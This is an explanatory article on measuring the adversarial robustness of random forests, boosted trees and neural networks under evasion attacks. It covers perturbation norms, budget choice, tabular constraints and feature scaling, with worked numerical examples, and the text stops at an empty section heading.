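# Comparing the adversarial robustness of gradient-boosted trees, random forests and neural networks on the same classification task

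## Random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier, without changing the model, to try to make the classifier label it wrongly. For example, a spammer might reword a message until it gets through a filter, or a malware author might alter a file until a detector no longer flags it. If the attack succeeds, the changed input is called an adversarial example.

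Researchers studied evasion attacks on neural networks long before they paid much attention to decision trees. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) still found almost no results on boosted trees when they wrote *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*. Yet trees are often used for tasks that attract attackers. In *XGBoost*, Chen and Guestrin (2016) list malware classification among the competition problems won with their widely used boosting system. Whether a random forest, gradient-boosted trees or a neural network is hardest to fool on such a task depends a good deal on how one measures robustness, and the reasons lie in how each model turns an input into a label.

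### From input to label

The input is a list of d features, x = (x1, …, xd), each of which is a number. Suppose there are two labels, +1 and −1. Each family computes a score from the features and assigns the label +1 if the score is above a cut-off, usually zero.

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a fixed threshold, for example x1 ≥ 0.45, and the result decides which branch the input takes next. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a number or a label. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, writes the tree as a sum, h(x) = Σ bj · 1(x ∈ Rj), where the regions Rj do not overlap and together cover the input space, and bj is the constant output in region j. Single trees tend to be poor classifiers, so random forests and boosted trees each combine many of them.

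*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defines a random forest as a collection of trees, each grown using an independent random draw, that each cast one vote for a label. Each tree has its own training set, drawn with replacement from the original, which leaves out about a third of the examples. At each node, the algorithm considers only a small random subset of features for the split. The trees grow to full size without pruning. Each tree overfits its sample, but the trees' errors differ and partly cancel. Breiman proved that the forest's error rate converges to a limit as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does not cause overfitting.

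Some forests average the probabilities in the leaves instead of counting votes, including the one described in *Ensembles*, a chapter in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn. The two rules can produce different labels. If three trees assign the label +1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, a majority vote gives −1, but averaging gives +1 because the mean probability is 0.57. Anyone attacking or testing a forest therefore has to use the rule that the forest applies.

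Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects what the earlier ones got wrong. Friedman's algorithm starts from a constant score. At each round it works out, for every training example, in which direction and how strongly a change in the score would reduce the loss (the measure of error that training minimises). It fits a small tree to those numbers and adds the tree to the total:

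F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η · h_m(x)

Here h_m is the new tree, and the learning rate η shrinks its contribution so that later trees can still improve the model. The algorithm never adjusts earlier trees.

Chen and Guestrin give a formula for the value in each leaf, −Σg / (Σh + λ), where g and h are the first and second derivatives of the loss for the examples in that leaf and λ is a penalty on large values. If a leaf holds four positive examples, each with a current predicted probability of 0.5, then under the logistic loss each has g = −0.5 and h = 0.25. With λ = 1 the leaf value is 2 / (1 + 1) = 1, and with a learning rate of η = 0.1 the tree raises the score of those examples by 0.1. The final score is the sum of hundreds of such corrections. A sigmoid function turns that score into a probability, which is above one half when the score is above zero.

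Random forests usually consist of deep trees, and boosted models of shallow ones. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) trained a forest of 80 trees with depth up to 22 and a boosted model of 1,000 trees of depth 4 to tell handwritten digits apart.

A neural network has no thresholds of this kind. In its simplest form each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and replaces every negative number with zero:

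h = max(0, W·x + b)

The cut-off at zero is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and a network that uses it is a ReLU network. The next layer does the same to h with its own weights, and the last layer returns a weighted sum as the score. Without the cut-offs, the whole network would be a single linear function, however many layers it had. Training adjusts all the weights together in small steps that reduce the loss.

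### Boxes and slopes

If a small change to an input crosses none of the thresholds in a tree ensemble, every tree ends at the same leaf, and the sum, average or vote over the trees stays the same. As Kantchelian and colleagues point out, K thresholds on one feature divide its range into K + 1 intervals, and the prediction depends only on which interval the value falls in. With several features, the intervals form boxes, and the score is constant inside each box. There can be a great many boxes, since a tree of depth 4 has up to 15 splits and 1,000 such trees have up to 15,000.

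The score jumps at the boundary of a box because even a tiny move across a threshold may put the input in a different leaf in every tree that uses that threshold. The score then changes by the full difference between the leaf values.

Unlike a tree ensemble, a ReLU network computes a continuous function, because it is composed of matrix multiplications and max(0, ·), which are both continuous. A small enough change in the input therefore makes only a small change in the score. As long as the same units stay above zero, the network is a linear function, f(x) = a·x + c. The full network consists of many such linear pieces, which meet at their edges without a step.

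In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast between tree ensembles and feed-forward networks. They trained a boosted model to estimate the likelihood that a breast mass is malignant. As one feature increased over a tiny range, with all the others fixed, the predicted likelihood dropped sharply and then rose sharply again. Three oncologists confirmed that this pattern made no medical sense.

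Neural networks are not necessarily more robust than tree ensembles. A network's score is continuous, but its label still flips where the score crosses zero, and a steep slope can put that crossing very close to the input. Continuity does help link the score to distance. Chandra and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. If L is finite, a change of size r can move the score by at most L·r, so an attacker facing a score of f(x) needs a change of at least |f(x)| / L. A tree ensemble whose score jumps has no finite L. A high score then means that many leaf values have to change before the label does, but the thresholds that would change them may all be very close to the input.

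The families also differ in how useful their gradients are to an attacker. The gradient is the list of slopes of the score, one for each feature. On a linear piece of a network it is the vector a, which the chain rule gives with little computation even for large networks. It shows an attacker which features to change and in which direction. For a tree ensemble the gradient is zero inside every box and undefined at the walls, so an attacker can't use it this way, but this doesn't affect how close the nearest wall is.

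### Budgets, distances and accuracy

A claim that a model withstands attack means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes evasion, which happens once a model is in use, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training. It also sorts attacks by whether the attacker can use the model's internals (white-box), can see only its outputs (black-box), or has something in between (grey-box). The white-box assumption is the right one for testing a model against the worst case, though it is often unrealistic.

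The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change δ, which is the list of differences between the altered input and the original. A norm measures this size, and four norms are in common use. The last column of the table applies each of them to a change that lowers two features by 0.05.

| Norm | Formula | What it measures | δ = (−0.05, −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of i with δi ≠ 0 | features changed | 2 |
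| L1 | Σ \|δi\| | summed change | 0.10 |
| L2 | √(Σ δi²) | Euclidean length | 0.071 |
| L∞ | max \|δi\| | largest single change | 0.05 |

Kantchelian and colleagues note that minimising L0 favours changing a few features by any amount, whereas minimising L∞ favours small changes to many features. L∞ is useless for binary features because every change to them has size 1.

Write c(x) for the label that the model gives to x. The minimal adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that flips this label:

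r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that c(x + δ) ≠ c(x) and x + δ ∈ C

The set C contains the inputs that can occur. Andriushchenko and Hein scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and let C be all such inputs. If a tree node tests x1 ≥ 0.45, an input that passes has to go strictly below 0.45 to change the outcome, so the size of the smallest change is a limit that the attacker can approach but not reach. Kantchelian and colleagues deal with this by stepping 0.0001 past the threshold.

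Two averages over a test set of n inputs xi with true labels yi follow from these definitions. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged inputs that the model classifies correctly:

clean accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[c(xi) = yi]

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change:

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) · Σ 1[c(xi + δ) = yi for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and xi + δ ∈ C]

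An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and its minimal adversarial distance exceeds the budget ε. Robust accuracy equals standard accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it can miss adversarial examples. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs with a proof that no permitted change causes an error, is a lower bound.

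Robust accuracy is computed as if the true label stayed the same throughout the budget, but sometimes it changes. Chandra and colleagues ran a checking tool on a published tree ensemble and found 258 changes in the predicted label near 2,200 test inputs. In 35 cases, training examples within the same small neighbourhood had different labels, so a change there was to be expected. In 137, all the neighbouring training labels agreed, and in the other 86 there were too few neighbours to compare. If the budget is too large, robust accuracy will count some correct changes in the prediction as failures.

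### One input, two models

Two models can agree closely on these measures and still differ, as a small example shows. The input is x = (0.50, 0.40), its true label is +1, and both features can take any value from 0 to 1.

The tree model adds up three trees with one split each:

- +1 if x1 ≥ 0.45, otherwise −1
- +1 if x2 ≥ 0.35, otherwise −1
- +0.5 if x1 ≥ 0.30, otherwise −0.5

The thresholds divide the square of possible inputs into six boxes with these scores:

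| | x1 < 0.30 | 0.30 ≤ x1 < 0.45 | x1 ≥ 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 ≥ 0.35 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| x2 < 0.35 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The input lies in the top right box, with a score of 2.5. The model has the form of a boosted ensemble, but it can also serve as an example of a forest. Averaging the three outputs divides every score by three without changing its sign, and a simple majority vote of the three trees happens to match the boosted model's label in every box.

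The network computes f(x) = 10(x1 − 0.45) + 10(x2 − 0.35), which is one linear piece of a ReLU network. A single hidden unit, h = max(0, 10x1 + 10x2), is enough to build it, with f = h − 8. The formula holds everywhere in the square because 10x1 + 10x2 is never negative there. At x the score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

To flip the tree model's prediction, an attacker has to reach a box with a negative score. Crossing either x1 = 0.45 or x2 = 0.35 alone lowers the score to 0.5, while crossing both lowers it to −1.5. Crossing both requires a change of just over 0.05 in each feature, which is 0.05 in L∞, 0.10 in L1 and 0.071 in L2. The only other way is to push x1 below 0.30, which requires a change of 0.20 in all three norms.

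The network's label flips when f falls to zero, so the two features must fall by a total of 0.10. Splitting the reduction evenly gives a distance of 0.05 in L∞ and √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071 in L2. The L1 distance is 0.10 however the attacker splits it. The two models are equally robust at this input in all three norms.

The network and the trees differ when the attacker can change only one feature. Lowering either x1 or x2 by 0.10 brings the network's score to zero. Lowering x2 doesn't help against the trees, because their score stays at 0.5 even at x2 = 0, so the attacker has to lower x1 by more than 0.20.

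| Smallest change that flips the label | Tree model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| L1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L2 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Size of the change when only one feature may change | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An attacker who can change one feature by up to 0.15 can evade the network but not the trees. The L0 distance is 1 for both models and does not reflect this difference, because it counts the features that must change without measuring the size of each change.

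The gradients also differ. The network's gradient at x is (10, 10), so lowering either feature lowers the score at the same rate. An attacker who moves each feature by 0.05 against the gradient reaches (0.45, 0.35), where f = 0 and the label flips. This single step is the smallest L∞ change that flips the label. The tree model's gradient at x is (0, 0), so a gradient-based attack stays at (0.50, 0.40) and finds no adversarial example, although one exists at (0.449, 0.349). An attacker who reads the thresholds from the trees finds it immediately.

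## Giving every model the same perturbation budget

In a fair comparison, the attacker has the same perturbation budget against every model, meaning that the set A(x) of altered inputs that the threat model permits for a test input x is the same for all of them. The safest choice is to define A(x) on the original data, before any model rescales or encodes the features. If model c uses preprocessing g, an input x with true label y then counts towards robust accuracy only if c(g(x′)) = y for every x′ in A(x).

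A(x) can be defined as a ball of radius ε around the input or as a list of changes that a fraudster could afford. The set should not depend on the training method. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), which compares several ways of training a classifier on tabular data (records with named fields), keeps the attacked features the same throughout.

The same ε gives every model the same perturbation budget only if their input features are scaled the same way. Suppose transaction amounts run from 0 to 1,000, with a standard deviation of 50. An ε of 0.1 lets the attacker change the amount by 5 if a network's inputs are in standard deviations, by 100 if a forest's inputs are fractions of the range, and by 0.1 if the boosted trees' inputs are unscaled. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mismatch by using one preprocessing pipeline and an L∞ budget of 0.1 for all three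 models it compares on financial data: a feed-forward network, an XGBoost model and a mixed ensemble.

Giving the attacker equal computing effort against every model is different from giving every model the same perturbation budget. On one of the fraud datasets, a black-box attack took Zeng and colleagues about 21 times as long against XGBoost as against the network. If they had stopped both runs after the same time, XGBoost might have looked more robust only because the search was unfinished. Effort determines how close an attack's estimate comes to the true robust accuracy, but it does not change which inputs are in A(x). A limit on queries can belong in the threat model, for example if a bank blocks an account after ten refused payments. The test then measures the model's accuracy against an attacker with ten tries, which can be much higher than its robust accuracy.

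### What each norm lets an attacker do

An L∞ budget limits each feature's change separately, so an attacker can move a hundred features as far as one. An L1 budget limits the sum of the changes, so moving one feature leaves less of the budget for the others. L2 lies in between, and L∞ attacks therefore tend to change more features than L2 attacks. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) ran five attacks on logistic regression and three kinds of neural network. On datasets with only numerical features, the L∞ attacks changed roughly 80 to 100% of the features in most cases. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises L2 distance, changed only 5 to 28% of the 50 features in a particle-physics dataset.

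For a linear model one can calculate exactly what the choice of norm does. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that the minimal adversarial distance of an input in the norm Lp is

r(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

An input's distance from a linear model's decision boundary is its score divided by the sum of the absolute weights for L∞, by their Euclidean length for L2, and by the largest absolute weight for L1. For example, two linear models might both give an input a score of 1, one using a hundred features with a weight of 1 each and the other using a single feature with a weight of 20.

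| Smallest change that flips the label | 100 features, weight 1 each | 1 feature, weight 20 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| L2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| L1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The one-feature model is five times as robust in L∞, and the hundred-feature model is twenty times as robust in L1. A decision tree with a single split 0.05 away from the input would have the same distances as the one-feature model.

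L∞ favours a single small tree over a dense network, because each split uses one feature while the network combines all of them, but it does not necessarily favour an ensemble of trees. Suppose the nearest box with the other label lies beyond k thresholds on different features, each at a distance t. Reaching it takes a perturbation of size t in L∞, t·√k in L2 and k·t in L1. An ensemble that spreads its decision over many features therefore loses the single tree's advantage and is vulnerable in L∞ for the same reason as a dense network, because the attacker can change every feature by t without exceeding a budget of t.

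Large changes to a few features could separate the families more, as in the earlier two-feature example. On a linear piece of a network, the effect keeps growing with the size of the change, but the leaf values of the trees that split on the feature limit how far an ensemble's score can fall. This cap protects an ensemble only if no single feature dominates it, so a boosted model that gets most of its score from one feature is easy to attack under L0. A model's robustness under a given norm therefore depends on how it relies on features, and one has to check whether the trained trees and networks differ in that respect.

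Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, point out that most work on robust trees uses the L∞ norm because it suits axis-aligned splits. An L∞ ball is a box, so one can check feature by feature whether it overlaps a leaf's region. This convenience is not evidence that attackers prefer L∞. The norm can also change which model ranks as more robust, even when both are neural networks. Risse and colleagues compared two robustly trained image networks and found one more robust at an L∞ budget of 2/255 and the other more robust at an L2 budget of 0.1. I would therefore not trust a ranking of trees and networks based only on L∞ if the real attacker can change only a few fields.

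### Choosing ε from the data

A budget should be small enough that the true label stays the same. To judge this, Risse and colleagues measured inter-class distances, the distances between inputs from different classes. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1 and removed duplicates and corrupted inputs. The table gives the smallest distances for three of their datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), human activities recorded by smartphone, and German traffic signs.

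| Dataset | Features | Smallest L∞ distance | Half of it | Smallest L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 19.16 |
| Human activity | 561 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 12.95 |
| Traffic signs | 3,072 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 31.46 |

An L∞ budget of 0.3, a common choice for MNIST, would be far too large for the traffic signs. The traffic signs have the smallest L∞ distance of the three datasets but the largest L1 distance. Each combination of dataset and norm therefore needs its own ε.

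No classifier can be perfectly robust once the perturbation budget reaches half the inter-class distance. Take two inputs u and v with different true labels, a distance D apart. Their midpoint m = (u + v)/2 is D/2 from both, since ‖m − u‖ = ‖(v − u)/2‖ = D/2. A classifier gives m only one label, which can't match both true labels, so m is an adversarial example for at least one of the two inputs. Risse and colleagues place the start of this trade-off at D, where one input can turn into the other, but it begins at D/2. For the traffic signs, D/2 is an ε of 0.035, or about 9 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

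However, a single close pair lowers the highest possible robust accuracy only slightly, to 99.99% in a test set of 10,000 inputs. To see how much a budget limits robust accuracy, one can link every two test inputs that have different labels and lie within 2ε of each other, then pick as many links as possible that share no input. Any classifier must fail on at least one input in each of these pairs, so 300 pairs among 10,000 inputs would limit robust accuracy to 97%. The smallest distance between inputs with different labels can also only shrink as the sample grows, and Risse and colleagues used at most 10,000 inputs for each of these three datasets.

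This ceiling comes from the data and is the same for trees and networks. It rules out values of ε that are too large, but it doesn't determine which smaller value is right. That depends on what an attacker can do, and several recent studies choose ε in other ways.

He et al. set the budget for each attack by testing where its success rate stopped rising. They tried budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 on features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and recorded this point for each attack, model and dataset. The most frequent value for each attack became its standard budget, which was 0.3 for all three L∞ attacks. This is a reasonable way to compare attacks at full strength, which was their purpose, but it would be a poor way to compare models. The differences between models may have disappeared by the time success levels off, and the budget itself depends on which models are tested.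 An ε of 0.3 is also very large for a record about a person. If ages run from 20 to 80, it allows a change of 18 years.

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, uses an L∞ budget of 0.05 standard deviations for a credit-scoring network and justifies it as consistent with earlier work. Kantchelian and colleagues, who wrote one of the two papers cited, experimented on handwritten digits. A distance between images gives no reason to think 0.05 standard deviations is a realistic change to a loan application.

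### Budgets for tabular records

Pixels are all measured on the same scale, and any of them can change slightly without making the image invalid. The fields of a record are often measured on different scales, and even a small change to some of them can make the record invalid.

Categorical features are usually one-hot encoded for neural networks, which gives each possible value its own column. A card-type field with three options becomes (1, 0, 0) for Visa and (0, 1, 0) for Mastercard. Switching between the two changes two columns by 1 each, a distance of 1 in L∞ and 2 in L1. An L∞ budget of 0.1 rules out this switch but permits changing Visa to (0.9, 0.1, 0), which doesn't correspond to any card type.

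Such impossible records can distort a comparison between model families. A tree that splits the Visa column at 0.5 takes the same branch at 0.9 as at 1, so the change has no effect on it. A network's score, however, moves by 0.1 times the slope in each of the two columns, so the attacker gains against the network from a record that nobody could submit. If the tree split at exactly 1, the distortion would go the other way, because even 0.999 would send the record down the other branch.

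Zeng and colleagues repair one-hot columns after each step of the attack on the network by setting the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. With a budget of 0.1, the original category stays at 0.9 or more and the others at 0.1 or less, so the repair keeps the records valid but always restores the original category. A single L∞ budget doesn't suit both categorical and numerical fields. If ε is below 1, the attacker can't change any category, and if it is 1 or more, the attacker can set every numerical field scaled to lie between 0 and 1 to any value in that range.

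Other fields are immutable. A borrower can misstate an income, for example, but can't edit a credit bureau's records. Zeng and colleagues use a mask, a list of ones and zeros, to cancel any change to these fields. On the online-fraud dataset IEEE-CIS, the attack produced an average of 93.7 valid records with flipped predictions when they only repaired categories, and 4.3 when they also applied the mask. They infer that the network relied mainly on fields the attacker couldn't change. If trees and a network rely on different fields, the same mask could protect one much more than the other. This would be a real difference in robustness if the mask correctly identifies the fields an attacker can't change.

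On the Lending Club loan data the mask had the opposite effect, and the count rose from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. It rose because all of the flipped records were valid with the mask, while only 73.2% were valid without it and the rest broke other rules. Dividing 2,071.0 by 0.732 gives about 2,830 flips in total without the mask, almost the same as with it. The network did not become easier to attack, because taking options away from an attacker never creates new adversarial examples.

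Some fields follow from others by a formula. In the loan data, the monthly instalment is

instalment = L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

where L is the amount of the loan, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about 332. If the attacker lowers the amount to 9,000, the instalment has to fall to about 299, or the lender's software could reject the record before the model sees it. Zeng and colleagues recalculate the instalment after every step. They do this after enforcing the budget, so the new instalment may lie outside it. A threat model should therefore say whether ε applies to calculated fields or only to the fields that the attacker sets.

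Often nobody has written the rules down. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them from the training data as denial constraints, which state that certain facts can't hold together. For example, a web page can't have 100% empty links and also have 20% of its links pointing to other sites. The paper checks the rules by measuring how many real test records satisfy them and how many deliberately broken records they catch. Rules that reject real records take legitimate moves away from the attacker and make models look safer, while rules that miss broken records make models look weaker.

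Integrity constraints can also seem to protect a model when the attack is bad at satisfying them. Sheatsley and colleagues argued from low attack success rates that these constraints make models more robust. Using constraints of the same type, Ben-Tov and colleagues raised the rate of valid, successful attacks to 87.6%, compared with at most 60.0% in the earlier work.

Even among valid changes, some are much harder to make than others. Ben-Tov and colleagues approximate the attacker's effort without any knowledge of the field. They limit the change in each ordered feature to one thirtieth of its range and then try to change as few features as possible. Kireev and colleagues instead set the budget in money. For each feature i they draw up a table of what it costs to change one value into another, with an infinite cost for impossible changes, and add up the costs:

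c(x, x′) = Σ ci(xi, x′i) ≤ ε

A change can cost more in one direction than the other. For example, a fraudster can switch to Gmail from an email provider that has stopped accepting new customers, but can't switch back. Suppose a new email address is free, a new phone number costs $5 and a stolen card costs $20. With $10, a fraudster can change the email address and the phone number but not the card. The records they can afford to create are the same whether the detector is a forest or a network, however the features are encoded or scaled. I think this is the best definition of a matched budget when the prices are known. If the prices are guesses, the models' ranking should at least stay the same when those prices are doubled or halved.

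### Scoring records that break the rules

Researchers have to decide how to count any invalid records an attack produces. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (November 2026) compared neural networks with kernel machines, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples. They used the CaFA attack on three tabular datasets and reported accuracy only for the records that satisfied the constraints.

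Some of the resulting numbers can't be robust accuracies, because they rise with the budget. On a bank-marketing dataset, the network's accuracy rose from 87.8% on unchanged records to 90.3% after the main stage of the attack at ε = 0.01. One of the kernel machines scored 89.5%, 90.5% and 91.9% at budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.075. This can happen because each figure covers a different selection of records. The study includes no trees and lists a comparison with boosted trees as future work, but the same filter would cause the same problem there.

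Giving every model the same perturbation budget can matter a lot. In a made-up example, two models classify the same 1,000 records correctly, and the attack then produces one altered version of each record.

| Outcome of the attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record, label still correct | 50 | 800 |
| Valid record, label now wrong | 50 | 150 |
| Invalid record | 900 | 50 |
| Accuracy among valid records | 50% | 84% |
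| Share of all records without a valid adversarial example | 95% | 85% |

Model B appears more robust if the invalid records are dropped, but model A does if they count as failed attacks. Dropping them is worse, because it tests A on 100 records and B on 950. Counting them as failures keeps the test set the same for both models, and Ben-Tov and colleagues do this by dividing the number of valid, successful attacks by the number of all test records. But it may greatly overstate A's robustness, since an attacker who respected the rules from the start might succeed on many of the 900 invalid records.

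The share of invalid records differs between model families. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same black-box attack without constraints on IEEE-CIS, 21.8% of the altered records were valid when the attack targeted the network, but only 3.2% were valid when it targeted XGBoost. They scored the models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks the rare frauds above legitimate transactions and is at best 1. The network scored higher before the invalid records were filtered out (0.109 against 0.037), but XGBoost scored higher afterwards (0.548 against 0.432).

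This reversal probably has little to do with robustness. The network's score on unchanged data was 0.433, so the filter had undone nearly all of the attack's effect. The same happened on the other two datasets with constraints. The filtered ranking may only show which model is better without an attack. Zeng and colleagues did not run this attack with the constraints built in, so their results don't show which family would hold up better against valid changes.

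Giving invalid records less weight, instead of removing them, has a similar effect. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) test a boosted-tree model for detecting network intrusions and give less weight to altered records that are invalid or far from the original. The model's worst-case robustness score was 73 out of 100 under attacks that ignored the constraints and 13 under attacks that respected them. They warn that a user could misjudge a model by testing it with unsuitable attacks, as the higher score shows.

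Part of that gap comes from an extra attack they ran only in the constrained group. HopSkipJump appears in both groups, and applying their formula to that attack alone gives 73 without constraints and about 56 with them. Without constraints, it changed the predicted label of 81.8% of the records, which the discount reduced to 0.12%. With constraints, it changed 42.9%, all of which counted. The discount correctly excluded the impossible records, but it couldn't reveal possible ones that the unconstrained attack hadn't searched for.

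The better method puts the rules into A(x) and restricts the attack's search to that set. If the attack finds no valid adversarial example, the evaluation uses the unchanged record, so every model is tested on every record in the test set. On the loan data, with the same network and the same ε, Zeng and colleagues obtained an average of 3.7 valid records whose label had flipped when they filtered afterwards, compared with 2,832.3 when the attack followed the rules at every step.

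## How feature scaling changes the comparison

Researchers usually rescale features before training a neural network, so that incomes in the tens of thousands and ratios between 0 and 1 end up at similar sizes. Tree ensembles work without this step, and many people skip it for them. Scaling can change the function a model learns. If the perturbation budget applies to the scaled features, scaling also changes which altered inputs the attacker may use, and this can reverse the robustness ranking even when both models stay the same.

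The common linear methods all compute z = (x − m) / s for each feature and differ only in m and s:

| Method | m | s |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | smallest value | range (largest minus smallest value) |
| Z-scoring | mean | standard deviation |
| Robust scaling | median | interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) |

### Effects on the trained model

Linear scaling makes no difference to a tree. It keeps the values of a feature in the same order, so the split x ≥ t separates the training examples in the same way as z ≥ (t − m) / s. The training algorithm chooses splits by how well they separate the labels, and therefore finds the same best split. If it puts the threshold halfway between two neighbouring values u and v, the new threshold is

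½ · [(u − m)/s + (v − m)/s] = [(u + v)/2 − m] / s

which is the old threshold on the new scale. Apart from rounding errors and the random draws in a forest, the predictions are the same for every possible input.

A non-linear transform of a feature can move a tree's split threshold even if it keeps the values in the same order. *Splitting matters* (Galili and Meilijson, 2016) gives an example with three training values, 1, 2 and 10, where only the last belongs to the other class. The midpoint rule puts the threshold at 6. Squaring the feature first puts it at (2² + 10²)/2 = 52, or about 7.2 in the original units. Both trees classify all three training values correctly, but they disagree about an input of 7. They also differ in robustness. An input of 2 has to rise by 4 to cross the first threshold and by 5.2 to cross the second, while an input of 10 has to fall by 4 and 2.8 respectively.

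Some software splits at one of the observed values instead, for example at x > 2. Order-preserving transforms don't affect this rule, but any increase, however small, moves an input of 2 across the threshold. Galili and Meilijson surveyed R packages and found that randomForest uses the midpoint rule and xgboost uses the observed-value rule. They calculate that a split based on ten examples misclassifies about 4% of new inputs under the midpoint rule and up to 9% under the observed-value rule. With a hundred examples, both rates are about a tenth as high, so the choice of rule matters most deep inside a tree, where few examples remain.

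Scaling affects a neural network much more than it affects tree ensembles. The network could cancel any linear scaling by adjusting its first layer, but gradient descent may not find those weights. If a weight w multiplies a scaled feature z = x/s, the slope in raw units is v = w/s. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score and η is the learning rate, one training step changes w by −η·g·x/s, and therefore changes v by −η·g·x/s². Without scaling, the step would change v by −η·g·x. Dividing a feature by s therefore has the same effect as dividing its learning rate by s². Optimisers that adapt the step for each weight weaken this dependence but don't remove it.

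Feature scaling can greatly change a neural network's accuracy while barely affecting tree ensembles. Pinheiro, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, trained 14 kinds of model with default settings and 12 ways of scaling. On a task of telling apart seven kinds of dried bean, a feed-forward network classified 29.8% of the test examples correctly without scaling and 93.3% with z-scoring. A random forest's accuracy went from 92.4% to 92.3%, and that of the boosted-tree system LightGBM from 92.8% to 92.6%. Scaling did not help the network on a small dataset of glass samples, where its accuracy was 70.8% without scaling and 69.2% with z-scoring, a difference of one test example. Pinheiro and colleagues did not attack the models, but anyone who compared robustness on the bean data without scaling would be comparing trees with a network that had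 hardly learned the task.

### What ε allows in raw units

Suppose the attacker may change every scaled feature by at most ε. A change of δj in the raw feature changes the scaled one by δj / sj, because mj cancels out. The attacker may therefore make any change with

|δj| ≤ ε · sj

Under min-max scaling, sj is the range, and under z-scoring it is the standard deviation. The table applies this to an income and an age.

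| Feature | Range | Standard deviation | ε = 0.1 after min-max scaling | ε = 0.3 after z-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | ±100,000 | ±9,000 |
| Age in years | 60 | 15 | ±6 | ±4.5 |

The smaller ε lets the attacker change income eleven times as much, but age only a third more, so no single conversion factor makes the two budgets equal for both features. To limit the income change to 9,000 after min-max scaling, ε would have to be 0.009, and the attacker could then change age by only about half a year. The same ε allows at least twice as much change after min-max scaling as after standardization, because a standard deviation can't exceed half the range.

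The same ε or distance can therefore mean different things in different studies. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) z-score the features for a network, a random forest and an XGBoost model, so their largest budget of 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) scale every dataset to between 0 and 1 to make results comparable across datasets. The smallest L∞ change that fooled their boosted models averaged 0.222 on a breast-cancer dataset and 0.004 on HIGGS, a dataset of particle collisions. These distances are fractions of the range, which tends to be wider in larger datasets because they include more extreme values. HIGGS has 10.5 million training examples and the breast-cancer dataset has only a few hundred, so scaling may account for part of the gap.

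A single study can also use both range and standard deviation as units. He et al. set their budgets as fractions of each feature's range, but they divide each change by the feature's standard deviation in one of their measures of how conspicuous an attack is. Changing the income above by a tenth of its range would add 3.3 to that measure, while changing age by a tenth of its range would add 0.4.

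### A ranking that reverses

In this example, two models each have one weak feature. Model A gives the wrong label once feature 1 changes by 0.2 of its range, and model B does so once feature 2 changes by 0.3 of its range. The standard deviation is 0.1 of the range for feature 1 and 0.3 for feature 2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful change, in ranges | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of that feature, in ranges | 0.1 | 0.3 |
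| Smallest successful change, in standard deviations | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Model B looks safer after min-max scaling, because an attacker with a budget of 0.25 of a feature's range can fool only model A. After z-scoring, model A looks safer, because an attacker with a budget of 1.5 standard deviations can fool only model B. The models and their errors are identical in both tests, so more test data or a better attack would not resolve the disagreement. Resolving it requires deciding how far a real attacker can move each feature.

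This reversal can only happen if the models are vulnerable to changes in different features. Trees and networks may well differ in this way, and scaling can contribute to the difference. If most incomes lie between 20,000 and 80,000 but the full range is 0 to 1,000,000, min-max scaling puts most of them between 0.02 and 0.08. A network with small initial weights may then learn to use income very little. A forest can still split at 45,000 and at 50,000, and a budget of 0.1, or 100,000 in income, lets the attacker raise almost any applicant past both thresholds. The forest would look fragile because it used a feature that the network barely used.

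### One budget for every model

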